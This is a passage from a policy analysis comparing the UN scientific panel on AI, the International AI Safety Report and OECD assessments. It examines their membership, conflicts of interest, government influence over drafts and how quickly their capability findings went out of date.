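An appointed team is easier to adapt. If a new subject becomes important, the chair of the International AI Safety Report can recruit someone who knows it for the next edition, while the UN panel has the same forty people until February 2029. But the UN's open call gave a chance to researchers unknown to the field's leaders, and a chair who picks his own team is more likely to pick people he knows.

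### Where they come from and where they work

The panel has 19 women and 21 men from 37 countries. China, Germany and the United States each have two members. By nationality, 15 members come from the UN's Western group (which also includes Australia, Israel and Türkiye), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. The spread is wide, but the Western group has more panel members than Africa even though it has about 30 countries and Africa has 54.

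Kherroubi Garcia (2026), in *Diversity of Thought and Experience*, counted members by where they work and found nine in the United States, four in the United Kingdom and three in Africa, compared with eight from Africa when counted by origin. The members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia and Saint Kitts and Nevis, for example, all teach at American universities.

Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, by a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, argues that this amounts to including mobile individuals rather than countries. A state can have a citizen on the panel while its universities gain nothing from the appointment. Kherroubi Garcia attributes the same pattern to Africa's brain drain but views the result more favorably, because people who have lived in several places bring more experience.

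Both are right about different things. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know very well how AI fails in West African languages, but she is less likely to know what a ministry in Dakar can afford to run. Some members do have that local knowledge. Three of them lead AI labs at public universities in Burkina Faso, Uganda and South Africa, according to *AI for Development research partners appointed to the UN's new expert panel*, from Canada's development research agency, IDRC. One of the three, Tegawendé Bissyandé, also works in Luxembourg, and Kherroubi Garcia counts him under that country. All three labs belong to a programme that Canada and Britain run jointly, so even this local expertise depends partly on rich countries' money.

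The panel is much narrower by discipline. Kherroubi Garcia noted a clear bias towards computer science and engineering, and counted two physicists and one member each from philosophy, environmental science, psychology, English, law and medicine. The panel has to assess AI's effects on jobs and growth, but only one of the short biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Leslie Teo's, mentions a career in economics. Teo is a former chief economist of Singapore's sovereign wealth fund and now leads the development of a language model for Southeast Asia. The panel is therefore well placed to judge whether a benchmark is sound, but has to rely more on other people's reading of the evidence about wages.

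About two-thirds of the members work mainly at universities or academic institutes. Four work mainly at American technology companies: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. Critics usually cite that number, which understates the panel's commercial ties. Three more members hold senior posts at other companies (Sberbank, the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing and CoastGIS), and at least four other members have founded or co-founded technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud.

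### The same people in several places

Four of the UN panel's forty members and the official who coordinates its secretariat are also listed as contributors to the 2026 International AI Safety Report.

| Person | Role at the UN Scientific Panel | Role in the International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Co-chair | Chair |
| Teresa Ludermir | Member (Brazil) | Senior adviser |
| Bernhard Schölkopf | Member (Germany) | Senior adviser |
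| Balaraman Ravindran | Member (India) | India's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | Coordinates the secretariat | The UN's nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel |

The other 36 members have no named role in the 2026 edition, so the same group did not write both texts. But the number of shared members understates Bengio's influence, because he has the final say over one text and helps lead the negotiations over the other.

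He also sits on a panel of 60 experts who help the European Commission apply the AI Act, the EU's law on AI, and who can alert it to serious risks from general-purpose models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report lists ten of the 60, including Bengio, as contributors or as informal reviewers of parts of it. Another of the ten, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the EU panel. The panel held a special meeting on loss of control in October 2026, a few weeks after the UN panel's brief on the same subject. If a European minister heard a similar warning from all three bodies, it would come partly from the same people.

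Some institutions also appear more than once. Princeton has two professors on the UN panel, the most the rules allow, and two other Princeton researchers worked on the International AI Safety Report. Qinghua Lu, Australia's member of the UN panel, is a research director at CSIRO, the national science agency. Liming Zhu, whom the Australian government lists as the country's representative on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, is also a research director there. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, says that four UN panel members belong to it. Mila, which Bengio founded and which supplies part of the Safety Report's secretariat, says that several people from its community also contributed to the UN panel's July report.

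Some overlap in membership is useful. The UN panel would have wasted much of the short time it had for its first report if none of its members had known the existing reviews well. People who serve on both bodies can also keep them from duplicating each other's work. The field has few highly experienced researchers, and a rule against serving on both would exclude some of them.

Agreement between the reports is weaker evidence when they share people and text. Suppose both conclude that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. A government could treat the second report as a check on the first if the two teams had worked separately from different studies. But if the second team included the first team's chair and started from the first report's text, the agreement mostly reflects the chair's earlier view. A government can check for this overlap by tracing the citations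 to see whether the reports rely on the same experiments. Few ministries have time to do so, so the bodies could help by marking findings that one has taken from the other.

The two bodies share leadership, but their findings still differ, for example in how they define loss of control. Shared leadership probably has more effect on which subjects get attention. Tucker and colleagues observe that the July report's emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk resembles the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members, though they don't doubt these members' integrity. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit organisation that researches safer AI, and Ressa has spent years campaigning against disinformation. Neither is likely to make money from a particular finding, but both have reputations tied to the importance of their subjects, an interest that a disclosure form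 covering only shares and salaries would miss.

### Should company scientists be members?

The case for including people from AI companies is that these companies build nearly all the leading models and publish only part of what they learn. People who have worked at a developer know which published tests its engineers take seriously and how its safeguards perform under pressure. Without them, a panel could easily mistake a marketing claim for a result, or spend a page on a problem that developers solved a year earlier.

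That argument supports some company appointments better than others. Tadesse runs a Microsoft lab in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Barral leads research and healthcare work. Both have valuable experience, but judging by their biographies, neither trains or tests frontier models as part of their job. Nobody on the panel works for OpenAI or Anthropic, so when the panel assessed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, it had members from competing companies but no insider to explain what had happened. Company scientists may also owe their employers confidentiality, which would prevent them from sharing some of the knowledge they were appointed for.

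The case against them does not require anyone to be dishonest. An employee of Meta, which has released models that anyone can download, may sincerely think that critics exaggerate the danger of such models. Savarese specialises in AI agents, which Salesforce sells and which were the subject of the panel's first brief. The panel settles its wording by broad agreement, so a few members who regularly ask for milder language can affect the text without blocking it. A competitor's employee might instead welcome a harsh finding about OpenAI.

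*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, offered a compromise. The core experts would have no direct ties to industry or government, but up to three company specialists could join each of the working groups that prepare the material. A separate industry council could also give its views. The UN panel has seven working groups, so this limit would allow up to 21 company specialists, far more than the panel has now, but none of them would help decide the final report.

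The UN did not adopt this plan, but the International AI Safety Report comes closer to it. None of the report's writers is listed as an employee of a company that builds frontier models, and companies only comment on the draft. This arrangement seems better than the UN's because it collects most of what companies know and leaves the conclusions to people who don't work for them. Its weakness is that a reviewer answers only the questions a draft raises, while a member can point out early that they are the wrong questions.

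### The objection to the Russian member

Ukraine abstained when the General Assembly appointed the panel. It supported creating the panel but expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) by UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe. Ukraine's representative said the nominee had close links to Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest.

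The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. His title means that he runs one area of the bank's work, not the whole bank, so Ukraine's description (at least as UNRIC summarises it) makes him sound more powerful than he is. The concern is still reasonable, because the Russian state nominated him and controls the company he works for, which uses and develops AI.

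But several other members have ties to their governments. Yutaka Matsuo chairs the expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Lu works for an Australian government agency. Disqualifying everyone with an official connection would remove them too. Neznamov's case differs partly because it combines ties to the state and a company, and partly because the war gives Ukraine good reason to distrust a Russian state employer. Ukraine objected before the panel had met, so its complaint concerned his position, not his conduct on the panel.

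The International AI Safety Report avoids the problem because its Expert Advisory Panel has no Russian nominee. The UN cannot easily do without one and still claim to speak to every government. A more practical answer is to apply the same rules to Neznamov, Matsuo and Barral, and to let outsiders see how those rules work.

### What members have to disclose

The General Assembly strengthened the rule on conflicts of interest during the negotiations, but only in some respects. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) encouraged candidates to disclose their interests, while the final resolution requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. However, the final text omits the draft's reference to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts. A member who holds shares in a chip maker might decide that the shares create no actual conflict and not disclose them.

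The resolution does not require the UN to publish what members disclose, but it does require donations to the panel to be published. The public therefore has a clearer right to know who funds members' travel than who pays their salaries.

Other bodies had already found several ways to handle this. Tucker and colleagues compare the European Medicines Agency, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the IPCC. The table also includes the EU's AI panel and the two AI assessments.

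| Body | What experts disclose | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Their interests, on individual forms | Each expert's form, in a searchable database |
| WHO | Their interests, ahead of meetings and reports | The disclosures |
| IPCC | Their interests, to a standing committee | Not the individual forms, which are confidential |
| EU panel on the AI Act | Their interests, in individual declarations | The declarations and biographies |
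| UN Scientific Panel | All conflicts of interest, at nomination and afterwards | Short biographies |
| International AI Safety Report | The rules call for openness about contributors' interests | Names and affiliations |

The IPCC's approach has some advantages. Experts may be franker on a confidential form, and a committee can look into a problem without embarrassing anyone. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) adds that serving on the IPCC carries so much prestige that misconduct would damage a scientist's reputation. But this deters misconduct only if someone is likely to discover it. Like the IPCC, the UN panel keeps the forms out of public view, but its FAQ doesn't mention a committee that examines them.

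The public has limited information about the UN panel's members. The panel's July report gives each member's name and country, so readers learn that Joëlle Barral is from France but not that she works for Google DeepMind. The UN's website does give her employer, but its biographies of Haitao Song and Carlos Coello Coello name none. The United Nations nevertheless introduced the report as the work of people "independent of any government, company or institution". Serving in a personal capacity means that members don't take instructions from their employers, but a member who works for Microsoft, for example, still isn't independent of the company.

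Readers would learn most from disclosures by the professors. Readers can already see that a Meta employee has an interest in Meta, but they can't tell from a university affiliation whether a professor has research grants, consulting fees or shares. The International AI Safety Report lists one of its two lead writers only as "Independent", which doesn't show these interests either.

Tucker and colleagues say that disclosure alone is not enough, because publishing the forms would leave the conflicts in place. They want a standing committee, balanced teams of authors, and rules on when a member must withdraw from a discussion. Withdrawal works well for a narrow question, such as whether one company's security was careless, but badly for a report on AI as a whole. Google has an interest in nearly every chapter of such a report, so its employee would have to miss most of the meeting. For broad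 reports, it would be more practical to let company scientists supply facts and comments but leave disputed wording to the other members.

Outside review can help as well. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a paper reviewed at RAND, an American research organisation, shows one way to do it. The reviewers had no financial interest in the organisations that the recommendations might affect, and they received the authors' full list of interests before they started. They had to judge whether the method favoured anyone on that list and whether the evidence supported the recommendations. The UN panel could do the same with little effort if it allowed time for outside reviewers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes further safeguards for auditors of AI companies, including public registers of interests and a waiting period before an auditor can move to a company they have audited. The panel could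 reasonably ask its unpaid members to list their interests in a public register, though a waiting period might be too much to ask.

Other bodies have started early on conflict-of-interest rules, although the usual objection to stricter rules is that they take time and put good people off. Staff at the UN Environment Programme, for instance, drafted the *Proposal for a conflict-of-interest policy for the science-policy panel* for a new panel on chemicals and waste while governments were still negotiating how to set it up. The AI panel's members write their own procedures, so they don't need anyone's permission to publish their interests. One of them, Bengio, has already done so as a member of the EU's panel, whose members' declarations the European Commission puts online.

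## How do member states shape the assessments?

Governments can influence an assessment in six ways: by setting the mandate, choosing the authors, commenting on drafts, approving the text, fixing the publication date and refusing to support the result. Any government can refuse its support, whatever the rules. Whether governments can use the other five depends on the body, and the IPCC gives them the most influence. The UN Scientific Panel's members write their own rules of procedure, but governments decided how the UN would choose those members, which subjects they must leave out and when they report.

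| | IPCC | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Governments agree the outline of each report | The General Assembly set it in 2025 | States asked for a report at Bletchley; the chair decides the scope | Member states agree the work programme |
| Authors | Governments nominate; an elected bureau selects | Governments may nominate; the Secretary-General proposes 40 names and the Assembly appoints them | The chair chooses | The secretariat recruits |
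| Drafts | Governments comment in formal rounds | No government review | Government nominees comment | Committee delegates comment on committee papers |
| Text | Governments approve the summary line by line | No approval | No approval | A committee approves many papers, but the AI Capability Indicators came out under the Secretary-General's responsibility |
| Date | Governments agree the schedule | The Global Dialogue sets the deadline | Roughly yearly, shortly before an AI summit | Committees and secretariat |

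Member states' influence is hardest to notice early in the process, when they set the mandate. Writers know when a delegate gets a sentence struck from their draft, and they can complain. But nobody drafts sentences on a subject that states left out of the mandate, so there is no deletion to notice.

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC's 195 member governments meet as a plenary, where each has a seat. The plenary agrees what each report will cover and elects a bureau of scientists, who select the authors. After years of drafting and comments, delegates and lead authors spend about a week going through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. A sentence passes only when no government still objects. The authors can reject wording that contradicts the report's full chapters, which governments accept as a whole without editing. IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses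 biodiversity, follows nearly the same procedure.

A government that has approved a finding can't easily disown it later. In August 2021 the governments, including those of Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, approved a sentence saying that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. A delegate who disputes this at a climate negotiation is contradicting a statement their own government approved.

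In Berlin in April 2014, government delegates cut about three-quarters of the section on international cooperation from the summary of an IPCC climate report, including most of the explanations and examples. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped lead the chapter on that subject, described the process in an open letter. Some of the delegates were also negotiating a climate treaty and did not want the text to weaken their position. They would agree only to a version that made none of them uncomfortable. The chapter kept its findings, but few ministers read the chapters.

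Governments can remove a true sentence much more easily than they can insert a false one, because the authors can reject false statements. Readers of an approved summary can therefore be fairly confident in what it says, but less confident that it includes everything important. For example, a delegate with a right of approval might have asked to drop the UN Scientific Panel's figure for the American share of the world's largest AI clusters.

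A government can later leave a body whose summaries it has approved. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC and IPBES, although earlier administrations had approved both bodies' summaries.

### What developing countries asked for

In February 2025, as talks on the UN Scientific Panel began, the Group of 77 (2025), the bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates together with China, asked for a structure "akin to the IPCC", the intergovernmental climate panel. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect the bureau, and independent scientists would do the research in working groups. The bloc also wanted the panel to have the power to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, especially about developing countries, but the final mandate covers only existing research.

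Costa Rica and Spain led the talks. Their outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), proposed a panel of independent experts and a selection committee to oversee the choice of members. The Group of 77 (2025) strongly rejected the committee in March, arguing that it was unnecessary if states elected the bureau. The bloc said the panel needed several tiers, with separate roles for governments and scientists, to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility.

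Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc, later described its aim as a "tenuous link" through which governments could give administrative guidance. That may be accurate for the later stages of the talks, but the bloc's first proposal went further and would have let governments choose the panel's leaders. Neither of its early statements mentions line-by-line approval, which a panel closely modeled on the IPCC would have had.

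Ressa explained the bloc's position sympathetically when she addressed the General Assembly in June 2026. According to UN Transcripts, she said the global South understands better than anyone what it means to depend on systems it did not build, cannot inspect and does not control. For such countries, a seat in a plenary would have been one of the few ways to question an account of AI based mostly on other countries' evidence. But a plenary doesn't automatically give poor countries an equal voice. At the IPCC, rich countries can send delegations large enough to follow several meetings at once, while a small country may have one person in the room.

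The EU was among the opponents of such a link. After the adoption, it said it had consistently put the panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### How the drafts changed

The first full draft, dated 19 March, proposed two committees to try to satisfy both sides. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to lead the work, and the General Assembly would elect 40 more people to contribute to it. The timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) shows that member states held five readings of this draft, more than of any later one.

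The May draft went furthest towards what the developing countries wanted. It proposed a Plenary on AI, a new body under the General Assembly that would meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work and give it input. The plenary would also elect half of the committee that appointed the experts, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). The next draft, 20 days later, dropped both the plenary and the appointment committee, as CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) explains, and for the first time described the panel's report as non-prescriptive.

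| Text (2025) | Choosing the experts | Reporting to governments |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20; the Assembly elects 40 advisers | The panel presents its findings at the Global Dialogue |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints all 40 members; states elect half the committee | Twice a year, to a Plenary on AI |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General proposes a closed list of 40; the Assembly appoints them | Once a year, to the General Assembly |
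| Third revision, 24 June | As before, with no more than two members per nationality | Up to twice a year |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | No mention of nominations by states; no more than two members per affiliation | Up to twice a year |
| Final text, 26 August | State nominations receive "due consideration"; both limits apply | Up to twice a year |

In *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), GPD, a digital rights group in London, criticized the June draft for giving states too much control over appointments and other groups too little. The Group of 77 and China, by contrast, wanted member states to have the leading role and could not support the draft, according to the same article.

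Two changes later in June partly restored what earlier drafts had contained, though they look like progress towards more accountability. The March draft required disclosure of interests, the UN General Assembly's draft of 4 June only encouraged it, and its draft of 24 June required it again. The number of meetings with governments went from two a year in May to one, and then back to a maximum of two.

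Governments lost some influence between the May draft and the final text. The plenary proposed in May would have helped choose the experts, while the meetings in the final text are only for the panel's co-chairs to give updates and "hear views". A government can use a meeting to complain about a report, but the panel doesn't have to change anything.

In the last weeks of the talks, the two ambassadors leading them, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects by a deadline. They did this on 17 July and gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon. The fourth revision was evidently not final, because a fifth, dated 1 August, accompanied the United Nations' *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025).

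The UN General Assembly's July draft, the fourth revision, left out nominations by member states, which mattered to developing countries. The adopted resolution restored them. But it also replaced the July draft's declaration for the Global Dialogue with a weaker outcome, although developing countries had wanted a clear one. On the day of the adoption, the Group of 77 (2025) said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and warned others not to mistake this for giving up its core priorities, which included meaningful participation in nominations and a strong intergovernmental framework.

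States agreed more easily on limiting the role of the UN's own agencies. According to Oweke, governments wanted the agencies to provide logistics, not advice. Early drafts named three agencies to support the panel, but the final text refers generally to capacities across the UN system. The same three agencies now supply the staff, so removing their names had little practical effect.

### The proposal for a council of states

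The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's proposal of April 2025 would also have given governments much more power than the final resolution does. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, wanted the General Assembly to elect a council of 40 member states for three-year terms. They modelled the council on the boards that oversee civil aviation and nuclear energy, which have 36 and 35 member states. The council would approve both the experts and their annual report.

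The voting rules would have differed from the IPCC's. Any state on the council could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the experts' wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 votes. This would have prevented one or two governments from deleting three-quarters of a section, as they did in Berlin. Morse and colleagues also thought that voting would be quick enough for a yearly report, but waiting for full agreement would not.

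Their plan had a weakness that the IPCC avoids. IPCC authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts the underlying chapters, but 27 governments on the council could overrule the scientists. A large enough bloc could vote to soften an accurate finding that was inconvenient for all its members. Those who proposed the plan accepted this risk because they expected governments to make more use of a report they had approved.

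The plenary in the May draft was the closest equivalent to the council, but the summary of that draft does not give it a vote on the report. Negotiators removed the plenary within weeks, and no later draft gave governments any power over the report's text.

### Why the panel can't study military AI

Governments have most clearly influenced the content of the UN panel's reports through a clause in the resolution's preamble that excludes military AI from its scope. The clause became stricter during the negotiations. The 4 June draft noted only that the earlier Global Digital Compact dealt with the non-military domain. The 24 June draft limited the resolution itself to that domain, and the July draft extended the limit to the activities of the panel and the Global Dialogue. The UN General Assembly kept the July wording.

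GPD warned during the talks that the limit could exclude many systems with both civilian and military uses. The panel has since read the limit fairly narrowly and covers criminals and terrorists, so GPD's fear has only partly come true. The panel still can't assess how armies use AI to choose targets, which is among the uses most likely to kill people. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks, which have no standing scientific panel of this kind.

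### The calendar and the money

The resolution set the first Global Dialogue for July 2026, but the General Assembly appointed the panel only in February. Governments therefore determined how long the experts had to review the evidence, which may have affected the report more than comments on a draft would have. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel does not control this political calendar. The next Dialogue is in May 2027, so the second report is due ten months after the first.

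The timing of a report also limits what governments can do with it. Under the February 2025 outline, the panel would have published before each Dialogue. The Group of 77 thought it was too early to specify this, and the final text requires only that the panel present its report at the Dialogue. In 2026 the panel published five days beforehand, which gave small missions little time to read the report and consult their capitals.

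Member states can also influence the assessments through funding. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support the panel within existing resources and encouraged states and others to contribute voluntarily. Tucker and colleagues list the donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund, and note that the report does not give the amounts or conditions. They found no evidence that donors had influenced the report, but they want a shared pool of money so that no government can link its contribution to a particular output. This would be sensible, since Bengio asked governments in June to keep funding meetings like the one in Madrid.

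### The vote of February 2026

The General Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote. At the same meeting, the United States demanded a vote on a different text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The United States did not call for a vote on the AI panel until February 2026, when the General Assembly appointed the panel's members.

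The General Assembly approved the appointments to the AI panel by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). The United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee. The other 72 member states recorded no vote. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with China and Russia.

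The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle a technology that she said would decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and criticised the selection as "nontransparent", the Inquirer reported.

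The panel has no power to regulate, so it can hardly stifle a technology. A government could reasonably worry that other states might pressure members, but one compliant member would have little influence. Bengio told the General Assembly in June that no member could veto the majority's view. Any member could have recorded a disagreement at the end of the report, but none did. The complaint about transparency is the strongest of these objections, since the UN never published how its reviewers weighed the applications.

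Other governments supported the appointments but wanted different things from the panel:

- China asked it to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves, as a "core issue". It also wanted the panel's methods and reports to reflect countries at different stages of development.
- Iran said that the panel must hear the voice of developing countries, and that these countries should benefit from impartial scientific advice.
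- The UK said that the panel's legitimacy depended on trust in its independence and rigour. It urged members to agree how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish these procedures.
- The EU, in a statement that Canada, Australia, South Korea and others joined, called on the members to uphold the panel's scientific excellence and independence.

The British request was the most practical, because readers could check whether the panel had met it. In July, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the panel to publish how it reaches conclusions.

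The Group of 77 (2026) supported the list and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Although it had lost the argument over a plenary the year before, it praised the Secretary-General's efforts to find experts from many regions. Broad membership gave developing countries part of what they had wanted from a governance link, but no control over the panel.

### Did the United States support the International AI Safety Report?

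The United States backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to support the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time* magazine in February 2026, the month of the UN vote. This is consistent with the Expert Advisory Panel no longer including a US nominee.

The refusal doesn't seem to have kept anything out of the report. Under the IPCC's rules, the United States could have held out for different wording, but with this report it could only comment or stay away. The report's independence made it easier to publish without the Americans. It probably also made it easier for them to walk away, because no American official had approved the text.

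The US government's lack of support for the report matters because most of the leading AI companies are American. A warning about their models has less political weight if their own government has declined to support it, however good the evidence. But the lack of support is weak evidence about the quality of the science, and American researchers continued to contribute to the report.

### What governments ask of the panel now

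Governments can still try to influence the UN panel by asking it questions, as they did at its first meeting with the General Assembly on 19 June 2026. The Group of 77 asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", particularly for developing countries. India aligned itself with that statement but urged the panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid prescribing policy. Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations.

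The EU politely framed its preferences as questions. In the written version of its statement, *EU Statement* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), it asked whether the panel would give equal attention to industrial AI, robots and other systems that don't work mainly with language. European manufacturers have a good deal of interest in such systems. The EU also asked for safeguards to keep panel members' employers out of the panel's internal discussions.

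Ressa distinguished interest, which she considered healthy, from interference. She told the delegates that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings and see its documents, and that members discuss any concern about undue influence among themselves. These protections are useful, but outsiders cannot check that they are followed.

Public requests from governments may have influenced the panel's choice of subjects. In June, Ressa listed some of the briefs under discussion, whose subjects included the environment, child safety, governance, space and financial markets. She did not mention capacity-building, which China had called a core issue in February and the Group of 77 raised again the day Ressa spoke. Capacity-building became the subject of the panel's second brief in November. The panel may have planned this already, and a summit in a developing country was a natural occasion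 for it. If governments did influence the choice, they did so in public and without changing the findings, which is how the meetings with the General Assembly should work.

### How OECD committees shape a text

At the OECD, governments exert much of their influence through committees. Delegates from the 38 member countries agree on a programme of work, usually for two years, and the secretariat drafts papers to carry it out. The delegates comment on the drafts, and the secretariat revises them. The committee then approves each paper and "declassifies" it, releasing a document that only governments could see until then. Committees often do this in writing, with a deadline for objections, much like the UN's silence procedure. The OECD works by mutual agreement, so one country that keeps objecting can hold up a paper or get a passage changed.

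The Secretary-General can also issue the staff's work under his own responsibility, as he did with the AI Capability Indicators, without needing member governments to agree with it. Readers can usually tell from the first pages which process was used. A note that a committee approved the paper means that every member had a chance to object, while a disclaimer about official views means that the governments do not vouch for the contents.

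The OECD's 38 members, most of them rich democracies, can agree more easily than the UN's 193, so an OECD committee can approve a fairly detailed text in months. But members tend to object to different things than outsiders would. The United States can ask for changes to a passage about American companies, while China, which is not a member, has no right to do the same for a passage about Chinese companies. India and Brazil, also non-members, take part in some of the OECD's AI work through a partnership, but China does not. A paper on which all members agree may look uncontroversial partly because the governments most likely to dispute it were not on the committee.

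## How well do the assessments track what AI can do?

An assessment describes AI as it was when its writers stopped collecting evidence. Readers get it some months later and keep using it until the next one comes out, so an assessment that was accurate when written can mislead a government about current systems.

### How old is the evidence?

The OECD had the longest delay between assessment and publication. It finalised its ratings in November 2024, seven months before publishing them, according to its *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report used evidence from before December 2025. The UN panel's figures run to about May 2026, and its report came out on 1 July.

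FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, gives a rough idea of what each publication missed. It has four difficulty tiers, and the UN panel's chart covers the first three.

| Publication | Evidence ends | Published | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Capability Indicators | November 2024 | June 2025 | The top score on Tiers 1–3 went from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by spring 2026 |
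| International AI Safety Report, second edition | November 2025 | February 2026 | By spring 2026, AI had passed the FrontierMath score that experts expected by 2030 |
| UN panel's *Preliminary Report* | May 2026 | July 2026 | By September 2026, AI had nearly solved the harder Tier 4 |

For the two newer reports, the wait for the next edition matters more than the delay before publication. METR, the non-profit evaluator, measures AI agents by the length of the software tasks they can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A chart in the report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI shows this length doubling every 4.6 months since October 2024. At that rate, it grows by about a third in two months and sixfold in a year. If the trend continues, a minister who opens the July report in May 2027 will read about agents that can complete tasks only a sixth as long as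 the latest agents can.

Some of the evidence is much older than the cut-off date. In July 2026 the panel cited a 2024 study to report that AI agents outperform human researchers on AI research tasks of up to two hours but are less successful at eight-hour tasks. The panel warned that the results were "a floor, not a ceiling", because models had improved since. Bengio and colleagues had cited the same finding in February as current evidence, without that warning.

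### Which statements held up?

The International AI Safety Report is the easiest of the three to check, because it lists things AI could not do and includes forecasts with dates.

Its forecast for FrontierMath was far too low. The best score on Tiers 1–3 was already 88% in spring 2026, above the 75% that experts had forecast for the undergraduate-level problems by 2030. The forecast and the score may not cover exactly the same problems, but Tiers 1–3 include problems above undergraduate level, so the comparison probably understates the error. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared that tier saturated, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

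The report also said that most experts agreed AI could not solve mathematics problems that need novel insight. Eight months after publication, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI described in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). The report's statement may have been fair at the time, but it gave readers no sense of how soon it might become outdated.

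The projections for software were also too cautious. Bengio and colleagues assumed that task length would keep doubling every seven months, so AI would handle tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. If AI could complete half-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025, it would reach tasks of a full working day in spring 2028 at that rate, or in early summer 2027 at the faster rate in the UN panel's chart. Even the faster rate now looks slow, since by the end of 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

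Publication delay explains only part of this error. The faster trend began in October 2024, more than a year before the assessment's cut-off date. A change of pace is hard to distinguish from a few unusually good models until it has lasted a while, but the assessment could have shown both rates.

Other statements lasted better:

| Limitation reported in February 2026 | Evidence in the UN panel's July report |
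|---|---|
| AI cannot generate text without false statements very reliably | Factual accuracy remains a weakness |
| AI cannot do useful household work through robots | Working with physical systems remains a weakness |
| AI performs worse in languages with little online text | The gaps persist and are not narrowing |

AI quickly got better at cybersecurity. The UN panel's July report includes results from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. The best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. One model also found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Bengio and colleagues' main conclusion about cybersecurity had been that it was uncertain whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. This was still true in July, because the same ability helps both.

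### Applying the OECD's language scale to 2026

Outsiders can apply the level descriptions in the OECD's scales to newer evidence. The illustration below, which is not an OECD rating, applies the language scale to evidence from the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The experts placed the best models of late 2024 barely at level 3 on that scale.

| What level 4 requires | Evidence from 2026 | Does AI meet it? |
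|---|---|---|
| Knowledge on the scale of the whole web | AI agents can browse the web and use software tools | Yes |
| A proper understanding of context, as in dialogue | Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, but studies of its use for mental health found harmful responses in 9% of interactions | Usually, but not reliably |
| Support for languages with little written material | In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" | No |

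One of the OECD's original reasons for a low rating largely no longer applies. Its experts found that 2024 models could not sustain careful analytical reasoning. That is hard to say of models that solve nearly all of FrontierMath, though models still invent facts.

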